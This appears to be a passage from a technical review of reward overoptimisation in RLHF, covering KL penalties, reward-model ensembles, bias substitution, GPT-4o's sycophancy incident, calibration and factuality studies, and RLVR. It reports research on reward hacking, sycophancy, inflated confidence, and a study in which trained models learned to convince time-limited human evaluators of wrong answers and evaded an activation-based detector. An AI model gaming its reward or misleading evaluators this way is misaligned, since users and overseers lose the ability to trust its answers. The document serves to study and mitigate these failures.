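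Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model answers as random draws whose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons carries information about at most 2M answers, and the best of m draws lies only about σ√(2 log m) above the average. They prove that the gain in true quality cannot exceed

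σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and may make the answers worse.

If pM is 1,000, the useful divergence is about 7.6. Ten times as much data raises the divergence to 9.9 but raises the ceiling on the gain by only 14%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root-logarithm form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. These experiments used best-of-n and reweighting of the reference model's answers, so they are weaker evidence about PPO.

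The theory assumes that labels follow true quality apart from random noise, so it doesn't cover mistakes that most raters share. Developers also rarely know p. The result is therefore more useful for judging how much extra data would help than for setting an exact limit on training.

### What a KL penalty can prevent

Gao and colleagues found that strengthening the KL penalty, the obvious defence against overoptimisation, worked like stopping training early. When they varied the penalty's weight, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the initial model. At the same divergence, a policy trained with a penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but no higher gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

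A KL penalty also gives little protection if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose one nonsensical answer scores 1,000 points above the rest, and the reference model gives it once in a billion attempts. A policy that gives it 1% of the time scores 10 points higher on average, but its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.15. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, who found that a KL penalty does not solve the problem when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger.

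Clipping the scores would limit this kind of damage, but it would not help with the earlier example, in which the wrong answer was common and scored only one point too high. To address that mistake, a developer needs an independent measure of correctness. An expert or a checker could mark the policy's answers at intervals during training, and the developer could keep the version with the highest accuracy rather than the highest reward.

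### Combining several reward models

Several reward models may make different mistakes. A developer can train the policy on their average score or on the lowest score that any of them gives an answer. Averaging works well when the errors are independent. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over k models is

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

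Averaging five reward models reduces the variance of their errors by 80% if the errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 40%, and no number of models can reduce the variance by more than half. Reward models probably share many errors, since they learn from similar data. Christian and colleagues found that reward models' rankings agreed much more closely with one another than with people's rankings.

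*Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles of reward models on human preference data. Earlier work by Coste and colleagues had found ensembles effective, but it used synthetic labels. In the 2023 tests, ensembles reduced reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting faults in the reward model, but several hacks survived. They survived even when the ensemble members had been pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately, so similarity between members doesn't fully explain the problem.

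An experiment on school mathematics had a similar result. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), language models judge the policy's solutions, so training needs no answer keys. With a single judge, accuracy on GSM8K first improved and then fell while the reward kept rising. Using several judges made the reward smoother, but accuracy still fell late in training. These judges were not reward models fitted to human preferences, but their average failed in the same way because the policy found incorrect solutions that all of them rated highly.

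Ensembles also require a lot of computation, because each member may be a large model and must score every answer. Duan and colleagues give this as one reason for building uncertainty into a single reward model instead. For a task that has a specification, the same computation may be better used to run a compiler or a set of tests, whose errors are less likely to match a reward model's.

### Collecting new comparisons during training

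A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers that raters compared. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that those answers come from the initial model and mostly deserve low scores, so the reward model is trained on few that deserve high ones. Iterated RLHF collects comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrains the reward model on them, then continues training the policy. Each round takes more time and adds labelling costs.

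Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and the constants stay the same, the final gold score rises by

b · d · log k

Two rounds therefore add 0.69 bd, four add 1.39 bd and eight add 2.08 bd. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many extra rounds as the one before. The rounds do not improve the part of the curve governed by a, which includes losses from random noise.

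Wolf and colleagues tested the idea with small models: a policy with 410 million parameters and proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million. A gold model with seven billion parameters supplied the labels. Each of four rounds added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every design.

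Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting from the initial policy each round was the most reliable option, because policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. However, restarting discards the previous round's policy training.

In this experiment, the gold model labelled every new answer by the same standard that Wolf and colleagues later used to judge success. Human raters, however, may miss a subtle mistake in every round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeated training can leave the policy and its evaluator with the same blind spots.

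### When correcting one bias creates another

A developer who knows that a reward model has a particular bias can try to correct it directly. Lamparth and colleagues show that such a correction can shift the problem elsewhere, which they call reward bias substitution. In their main experiment, they trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. Their reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top scorer on RewardBench 2. To discourage long answers, they changed the reward to

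r_new = r − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

The researchers trained twelve policies for 600 steps each, four at each value of λ (0, 4 and 8), and kept β at 0.02. With λ = 8, an answer loses two points for every 25 extra tokens.

They then tested each policy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, the policy also stated the probability that its answer was right, and a language model graded the answers. AUROC, in the table below, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the stated confidence is uninformative.

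| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and MMLU accuracy held steady. But at λ = 8 the policies answered far fewer TriviaQA questions correctly while expressing slightly more confidence. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the base model's level, so the penalty caused these changes, not RLHF alone. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the correction worked.

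Only the stronger penalty clearly reduced TriviaQA accuracy. The 95% interval for accuracy was 29% to 52% at λ = 8 and 53% to 58% without a penalty, but the interval at λ = 4 overlapped with the no-penalty interval. The penalty did not significantly affect the policies' tendency to change an answer when a user objected.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty shifts the optimisation from length to confidence, because it discourages hedging and reward models already score hedged answers lower, as Fein and colleagues found. But stated confidence rose by only four points, while accuracy fell by fifteen, so most of the overconfidence came from worse answers. The penalty was harmful, but the experiment did not isolate the mechanism. A penalty this strong might have damaged the policy's answers in some other way, and the researchers tested only one starting policy and one reward model.

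### Why a fixed test set can miss the new bias

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed test set can always show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. In their proof, the reward is the sum of three features, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. Only quality has real value, and the correction removes length from the reward.

If the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution, training shifts each feature's average by that feature's covariance with the reward, divided by β. The table adapts their example, with β = 1 and every feature scaled to a variance of 1. The correlations are across the reference model's answers, and the changes show how training with the corrected reward differs from training with the original one.

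| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, with a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias relocated |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so any score calculated on the test set is the same too. This would be true even if the test set recorded the exact quality of every answer. The rows differ in their reference model, which determines what else changes when the policy writes shorter answers.

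The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also requires the test answers to come from a source other than the reference model. If developers test on the reference model's answers and know β, they can estimate how the best policy would behave by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference model rarely gives, which is also when overoptimisation is most likely.

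A second theorem gives a sufficient test, which compares the policies trained on the original and corrected rewards by measuring true quality and every other spurious feature of interest. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-n or a short training run with at least two reference models, and reporting at least length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. The test requires a way to measure correctness, and it cannot reveal shifts in unmeasured features.

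None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track the other features, and the remaining thirteen did not measure whether the trained policy's true quality had improved. The survey shows that these works have not ruled out such a shift, but it does not show that their corrections fail.

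One of the retested methods estimates the effect of length from many answers and subtracts it from the score. On a general set of prompts, this cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But that correlation was calculated across answers to different prompts, whereas training compares answers to the same prompt. When answers were compared this way, four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before. In one test on school mathematics, best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

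### GPT-4o and users' approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but soon withdrew the update because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. On 29 April, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to its fuller account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model handled memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

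OpenAI also believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, as quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models. A small change in the balance between two rewards can greatly change which answer a model gives. Suppose the primary reward scores an accurate answer one point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer two points higher. With weights of 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.2 on user feedback, the accurate answer leads by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, this change in weights reduces the accurate answer's share from 98% to 12%.

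The faulty signal therefore measured users' immediate approval, which rewards accuracy only when users can recognise it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off before release, but OpenAI went ahead after positive trials with users. Those trials were poorly suited to detecting the fault because they relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged.

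OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. It did not publish the weight of the new reward or an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell whether the thumbs-up data alone would have caused the problem. The company also gave no figures for how the update affected factual accuracy.

### A reward for one personality spreads

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less harmful fault that is easier to trace. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and it rose again with later models. Responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so on average they used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

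OpenAI compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward that encouraged the Nerdy style was higher for outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. The reward was meant to measure playfulness, and these words were spuriously correlated with playfulness.

The developers applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but the habit grew by nearly the same proportion when the prompt didn't ask for it. The policy uses the same network for every prompt, so training on one kind of request can change its answers to others. The formula for the best policy doesn't account for this effect because it treats each prompt separately. OpenAI also reused some of the model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, which could reinforce the habit in the next model.

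OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the words.

OpenAI did not disclose whether the Nerdy reward came from a model fitted to human preferences or from an LLM judge with written instructions. The 76.2% figure shows how often the reward favoured creature words, but not by how much. OpenAI also did not report training the same model without the reward, so the evidence for its explanation is strong but circumstantial.

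The investigation succeeded partly because a goblin is easy to notice and count. A wrong physical constant or an invented legal exception could spread the same way without attracting complaints. Someone who knows the subject would have to spot such a mistake before a developer could use OpenAI's method of comparing the rewards of answers with and without it.

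## What the fine-tuned model gets wrong on tasks that need exact knowledge

Patients with rheumatoid arthritis often take the drug methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them. An answer with "daily" in place of "weekly" is as long, fluent and confident as the correct one. The same is true of a derivation with one wrong sign, a structural formula with one wrong atom, or a correctly formatted citation of a court case that doesn't exist.

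One error among twenty statements usually makes an exact answer wrong, though it does little harm to an essay. If each statement is correct 98% of the time, independently of the others, an answer of 20 statements is entirely correct 67% of the time, and one of 30 statements only 55%. A reward model that gives higher scores to fuller answers can therefore lower the share of fully correct answers even if no single statement becomes less reliable. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score, because a single number can't preserve everything that distinguishes them.

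Comparing a model before and after training on a learned reward shows whether such errors became more common, but not why. The model may have lacked the knowledge since pretraining, learned to make the errors from supervised examples, or been affected by the wording of the test prompt. The main comparisons below date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now old or small, so they are better evidence of how a reward changes a model than of how often current models make these errors.

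### Confidence that accuracy does not support

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A model that claims 90% confidence in every answer and is right half the time has an ECE of 40 points.

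In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two existing models before and after preference training. They asked each version to answer common-sense questions and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. After training, the ratings clustered near the top of the scale.

To test whether reward models encourage this, the researchers took answers from RewardBench and added a random confidence rating to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy of an answer above the low-confidence copy, whether the answer was good or bad. Preference datasets rarely contain such ratings, so the reward models were probably extrapolating from a general bias toward a confident tone.

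The team then trained Llama 3 8B in several ways. The first version used ordinary PPO with prompts that never asked for a confidence rating. The second used the same reward model, but a quarter of its single-turn prompts asked for a rating. The third used the second version's prompts with a recalibrated reward model, which the team had fine-tuned to reward high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The second and third versions differ only in the reward model, so comparing them isolates its effect.

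A fourth version left the reward model alone and adjusted its score instead. If r is the score of the answer without its confidence rating, r̄ a running average of such scores, and s the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the new reward is

r_new = r + 2 (r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

When r̄ is 1, an answer that claims 90% confidence gains 0.8 points if it scores 2 and loses 0.8 points if it scores 0.

The table gives results on professional exam questions that the model answered without writing out its reasoning. The last column estimates the model's average confidence by adding its expected calibration error (ECE) to its accuracy, which is exact when the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

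| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 43.1 | 91% |
| Ordinary PPO | 50.5% | 40.8 | 91% |
| PPO with confidence prompts, original reward model | 50.1% | 49.5 | 99.6% |
| The same prompts, recalibrated reward model | 50.2% | 38.5 | 89% |
| PPO with the adjusted score | 48.0% | 33.2 | 81% |

With the original reward model, the policy reported nearly 100% confidence but got half the questions wrong. On a counting task and on school mathematics answered directly, its accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) add up to exactly 100%, as they would if it had reported full confidence in every answer. Changing only the reward model lowered the estimated confidence by about 11 points without affecting accuracy.

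The evidence against ordinary PPO is much weaker. Leng and colleagues write that it worsened calibration, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, ECE fell after PPO in nine of twelve tests. With Mistral 7B answering directly, ECE moved by less than two points on every dataset. Stated confidence also did not change in Lamparth and colleagues' 2026 runs without a length penalty. A biased reward model seems to do the most damage when training prompts ask for a confidence rating, because the policy can then raise its reward just by changing the rating.

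ECE can also fall without the model becoming less confident. When Llama 3 8B wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics, PPO cut its ECE from 43.7 to 25.7 points because accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. The model's estimated average confidence also rose, from 98.5% to 99.6%, and it remained just as confident in its wrong answers.

With both repairs, the models' confidence ratings were nearly useless for spotting errors on the professional exams. The chance that a correct answer had a higher rating than a wrong one was 49% with the recalibrated reward model and 53% with the adjusted score. The models had lowered their confidence for correct and wrong answers alike. Both repairs also treat a preferred or above-average answer as correct without checking it against an answer key, so a persuasive wrong answer still earns a bonus for confidence.

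### Longer answers with more wrong facts

Biographies are convenient for testing factual accuracy because a program can split them into single facts and check each one against Wikipedia. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used this method to track the accuracy of Llama 2 70B through supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written answers and then DPO on preference pairs. For DPO, the fine-tuned model graded its own answers on how well they followed instructions. The team also ran DPO with a different grader, which looked up each claim and scored an answer by the share of its facts that were correct.

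The table also covers 241 factual questions from AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following. Each cell gives the average share of facts that are correct, followed by the average numbers of correct and wrong facts per answer.

| Llama 2 70B | Biographies | General factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with five examples in the prompt | 53.1% (15.3 correct, 13.5 wrong) | not reported |
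| After supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% (21.1 correct, 26.8 wrong) | 38.6% (16.7 correct, 29.0 wrong) |
| Then DPO for instruction following | 42.3% (24.6 correct, 35.0 wrong) | 41.6% (22.9 correct, 34.6 wrong) |
| Or DPO for factual accuracy | 47.1% (19.8 correct, 23.9 wrong) | 48.2% (17.5 correct, 19.0 wrong) |

A GPT-4 judge preferred the model trained for instruction following to its supervised predecessor 73% of the time. The preferred model's biographies were 22% longer, but most of the added facts were false, with 3.5 more correct facts and 8.2 more wrong ones per biography. Its answers to the general questions were 64% longer, with 6.2 more correct facts and 5.6 more wrong ones, and the share of correct facts rose slightly. Both tests therefore showed more correct facts but also more false ones, which may be acceptable to someone who wants an overview but not to someone who will act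 on every line.

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the share of correct facts in the biographies by 8.4 points, while the reward, applied through DPO, lowered it by 2.4. Part of the first drop may have occurred because only the pretrained model had the five examples in its prompt. The last two rows are better evidence of the reward's effect, since both models started from the same point and differ in the preference pairs they learned from. The model trained for instruction following wrote 11 more wrong facts per biography than the one trained for accuracy. However, its grader was a language model judging its own answers, not a reward model fitted to human choices, so the experiment shows that rewarding helpfulness can increase factual errors but does not prove that human raters would have the same effect.

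A smaller experiment with Llama 2 7B shows that training on correct preference labels can still make a model less accurate. When the model had access to retrieved documents, 55% of the facts in its biographies were correct, compared with 39% without them. Lin and colleagues then used DPO to train the model to prefer the biographies written with retrieval over those written without it, and accuracy fell to 23.5%. When they instead chose both the preferred and rejected biographies from the model's unaided attempts, accuracy rose to 41.6%. They argue that the biographies written with retrieval contained facts the model had never learned, so it learned to make similar claims without the knowledge to get them right. The same problem could arise when experts write the preferred answers.

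The FLAME method builds on this result. For factual questions, it replaces the human-written examples in supervised fine-tuning with the pretrained model's own answers. It then combines both kinds of preference pairs in DPO. The resulting model's biographies were 47.9% accurate, with an average of 28.5 wrong facts each. The pretrained model's biographies were more accurate, at 53.1%, but contained far fewer facts. A judge rated the FLAME model's instruction following about as highly as the standard version's.

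### Wrong answers that people accept more often

If a learned reward teaches a model to sound right, people who check its answers should become easier to fool. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with about 150 hours of human evaluation. (This is a different team from the one that studied policy regret.)

In the reading task, a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against one of two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of answers and arguments from this task, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For each question, one of 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

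In the programming task, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote solutions to competition problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the DeepSeek model earned a reward for passing the two easiest of a problem's official tests, of which there are 34 on average. That reward correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two students' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

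Training hardly changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts considerably.

| | Reading, reward from this task | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming, two easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

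Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. In the first column, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct and that evaluators accept 80% of the correct ones. With a false-positive rate of 46.7%, an accepted answer is correct 63% of the time. At 70.2%, it is correct only 53% of the time, so approval adds almost no information.

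The evaluators tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the experiment, 71% to 90% of them still made more errors after the model was trained. The programming result is the least certain of the three, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

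As a control, the researchers also trained policies with accurate rewards, rewarding the reading model only for correct answers and the programming model only for passing every official test. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. All the policies started from the same models and went through the same kind of training, so this is strong evidence that the reward, not pretraining or PPO, made wrong answers more persuasive. The evidence bears directly on learned rewards only in the reading task, because the imperfect programming reward came from a weak checker.

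The evaluators' comments suggest why they accepted wrong answers. Both the original and the trained reading model invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or contradicted its conclusion, while the trained model's was consistent and included plausible statistics. In programming, the trained model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

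A detector that reads the model's activations did little better than guessing on the trained programming model, although a similar method had identified a deliberately sabotaged model's bad programs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99.

The time limits probably raised the false-positive rates. An ordinary reader would need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. An expert with unlimited time would catch more errors. But many users, like the evaluators, won't have read the whole document, because they ask a model to avoid doing so.

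### False premises in medicine

A patient might write, "As we know, antibiotics shorten a cold, so which one should I take?" A model that names an antibiotic follows the instruction but endangers the patient. There is good reason to suspect that a learned reward encourages this, because Fein and colleagues found that reward models often favour a user's wrong suggestion, and OpenAI, in its rubric for ordinary users, told the judge to prefer answers that accept the premise.

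The effect on the trained policy is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT sometimes answered questions as if their false premises were true. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories before stating that no hard evidence supported them. The researchers suspect that the training prompts contained too few false premises for the model to learn how to handle them. If so, even a perfectly accurate reward model would not have prevented the error.

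*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on 200 questions about health, 100 about finance and 100 about law. Each question opens with a false claim stated confidently ("As we know…"). A language model judged whether a reader of the answer would realise that the claim was false. The best model, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3, corrected an average of 94.7% of the false claims across the three fields, excluding meaningless responses. GPT-5 also scored consistently high.

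All six models have been through post-training, so post-training doesn't routinely make a model accept false premises. Failures in the remaining 5% or so of cases could still be dangerous in a clinic, where users don't know which of their beliefs are false. But the benchmark can't show whether a learned reward helped or hurt, because it compares different finished models rather than one model before and after training, and those models differ in size, pretraining data and every later stage.

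Another limit of the scoring is that it counts only whether a model corrects false claims, so a model that disputed everything a user wrote would get full marks. A fairer test would pair each false premise with a true one in the same wording and also count wrongful corrections. Running it on one medical model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether training had made the model more deferential, more argumentative or better at telling true premises from false ones. The test should also vary how confident the user sounds, because earlier work that Szelestey and colleagues cite found that small models were more likely to accept a false claim when the user seemed sure of it.

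### When human feedback made models more truthful

InstructGPT, the first large application of RLHF, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The gain didn't depend on a special prompt, and it held for questions that the benchmark's writers had not selected to fool GPT-3. But the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

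OpenAI's research announcement *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives separate figures for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The second row of the table covers tasks such as summarising.

| | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA score | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Answers with invented information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |

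All of the gain on TruthfulQA came during reinforcement learning, but the rate of invented information also more than doubled during that stage, after falling during supervised fine-tuning. (The paper's figure of 21% for InstructGPT pools models of several sizes, which may explain the difference from 17.2%.) Reinforcement learning therefore improved one kind of accuracy and damaged another, and the damage is not visible in the usual comparison of GPT-3 with InstructGPT.

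The results on the two tests may differ because raters notice some errors more easily than others. A rater can often recognise a popular misconception, so the reward model would have learned from the comparisons to penalise it. To spot an invented detail in a summary, a rater has to check the text line by line, and a fuller summary may look better at a glance. If this is right, RLHF should help most with errors that raters notice easily. That would make it useful for removing myths from general advice, but less useful to a chemist who needs exact facts.

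The instructions to raters also matter. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much, for example by saying that the effect of firing a cannonball at a pumpkin was impossible to predict. They had told their labelers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that the reward model learned this. When a prompt invited the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to withhold an answer rather than confidently state a falsehood, and it did this better than GPT-3. In contrast, the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave hedged answers lower scores. Learning from preferences therefore does not have to make a model overconfident, and developers can use it to make a model more cautious, even too cautious.

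### Whether training changes what a model knows

A common view is that a language model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and RLHF mainly changes how the model expresses it. The amounts of data and computation support this. A ranking of nine answers can convey at most log₂(9!), or 18.5 bits of information, so the rankings for the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model contained at most about 76 kilobytes, less than a short book. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. These figures don't rule out RLHF adding knowledge, because the reward model also starts from a pretrained language model and could pass on some of that model's knowledge.

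The school mathematics results from Leng and colleagues also fit this view. PPO raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 19 points when the model wrote out its reasoning, but accuracy fell from 12.2% to 11.0% when it answered directly. If training had added mathematical knowledge, both scores should have risen at least somewhat. More likely, the model became better at setting out its steps or finishing in a form that the grader could read. Mistral 7B's accuracy barely changed in either format. The jump in Duan and colleagues' TriviaQA results fits the same view.

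Training can also make a model worse at tasks it could already do. After ordinary PPO, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension and on translation from French to English, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. Mixing text prediction on pretraining data into PPO recovered much of the loss, and the model did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations. Strengthening the KL penalty didn't fully recover the reading scores at any setting, and it sharply reduced the reward. These results can't show whether PPO erased part of the ability or only made the model less likely to use it.

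The distinction offers limited reassurance to someone who needs a correct answer. Suppose a model used to give the right dose in 70% of its answers and now gives it in 5%. The knowledge is still there, and a hundred samples would almost certainly include the right dose, but a user who asks once will probably get a wrong one. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. A better reward could make the right answer common again if it still turns up among many samples. If it never does, the model needs new training data or access to documents, because changing the reward won't supply the missing fact.

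### A before-and-after test

A developer can run the following test on any domain where experts are able to mark answers.

1. Collect at least 500 questions that do not appear in training, and have experts agree on the acceptable answers before anyone sees the model's. Include pairs of questions with true and false premises.
2. Save the policy at several strengths of training, measured by KL divergence from the reference model. Test the reference model as well, and the pretrained model if possible, so that the effects of supervised data don't get blamed on the reward.
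3. Give every version the same prompts and sampling settings, and ask for a confidence rating in the same words.
4. Have experts mark the answers without knowing which version wrote them.
5. Have people who resemble the intended users judge the answers without the key and within a fixed time. No one should see the same question twice. Calculate their false-positive rate on questions that every version got wrong, and check how often they reject correct answers.
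6. Repeat the training with one change, a reward based on correctness or a corrected reward model. If false positives or confidence rise only in the original run, the original reward is the likely cause.
7. For questions that a later version newly gets wrong, sample 100 answers to see whether the right one still appears.

Using the same questions throughout training makes small changes in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, 40 go from right to wrong during training and 25 go from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 3 points, with a standard error of about √(40 + 25) / 500, or 1.6 points. Two separate sets of 500 questions would give a standard error of about 3 points. Even with the same questions, a fall of 3 points is not quite conclusive, and detecting smaller losses would require more questions.

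The developer should report reward, accuracy, confidence and false positives separately, because an average of the four could hide a serious fault. The numbers in this table are invented to show the pattern to look for.

| KL divergence (invented data) | Average reward | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Evaluators' false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 62% | 74% | 31% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 63% | 80% | 38% |
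| 8 | 1.7 | 62% | 87% | 49% |
| 20 | 2.3 | 61% | 93% | 60% |

If these rates held for 1,000 new answers, evaluators would accept about 118 wrong ones from the first version and about 234 from the last. A developer would miss this difference by looking only at the reward, which is highest for the last version, or only at accuracy, which is about the same for all four. If a control run with the same number of steps, trained on the experts' marks, left the false-positive rate near 31%, the developer would have good grounds to blame the learned reward and replace it, rather than just stop training earlier.

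## Replacing the learned reward with a formal check

Software can check whether a proposed molecule has impossible bonds, and a compiler can check whether a program is valid C++. For tasks like these, a developer can replace the reward model with a checker and train the policy on its results. The policy can then no longer exploit raters' preferences, but it can still exploit any gap between what the checker tests and what the user needs.

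### Verifiable rewards

This approach is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open language models. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that returns a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. For a mathematics problem, the function extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. Training this way improved the models' school mathematics and left their performance on other tasks about the same. The gain over the starting model shows that the method works, but not what a learned reward would have achieved.

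GRPO compares the reward for each answer with the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. If three of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each correct answer gets a weight of +1.29 in the update and each wrong one gets −0.77. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the approach popular. Its first model, R1-Zero, learned mathematics, coding and logic from two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning, whether they scored whole answers or single steps, because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the pipeline.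 The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the full R1 model still used learned preference rewards in its last training stage, which covered all kinds of prompts.

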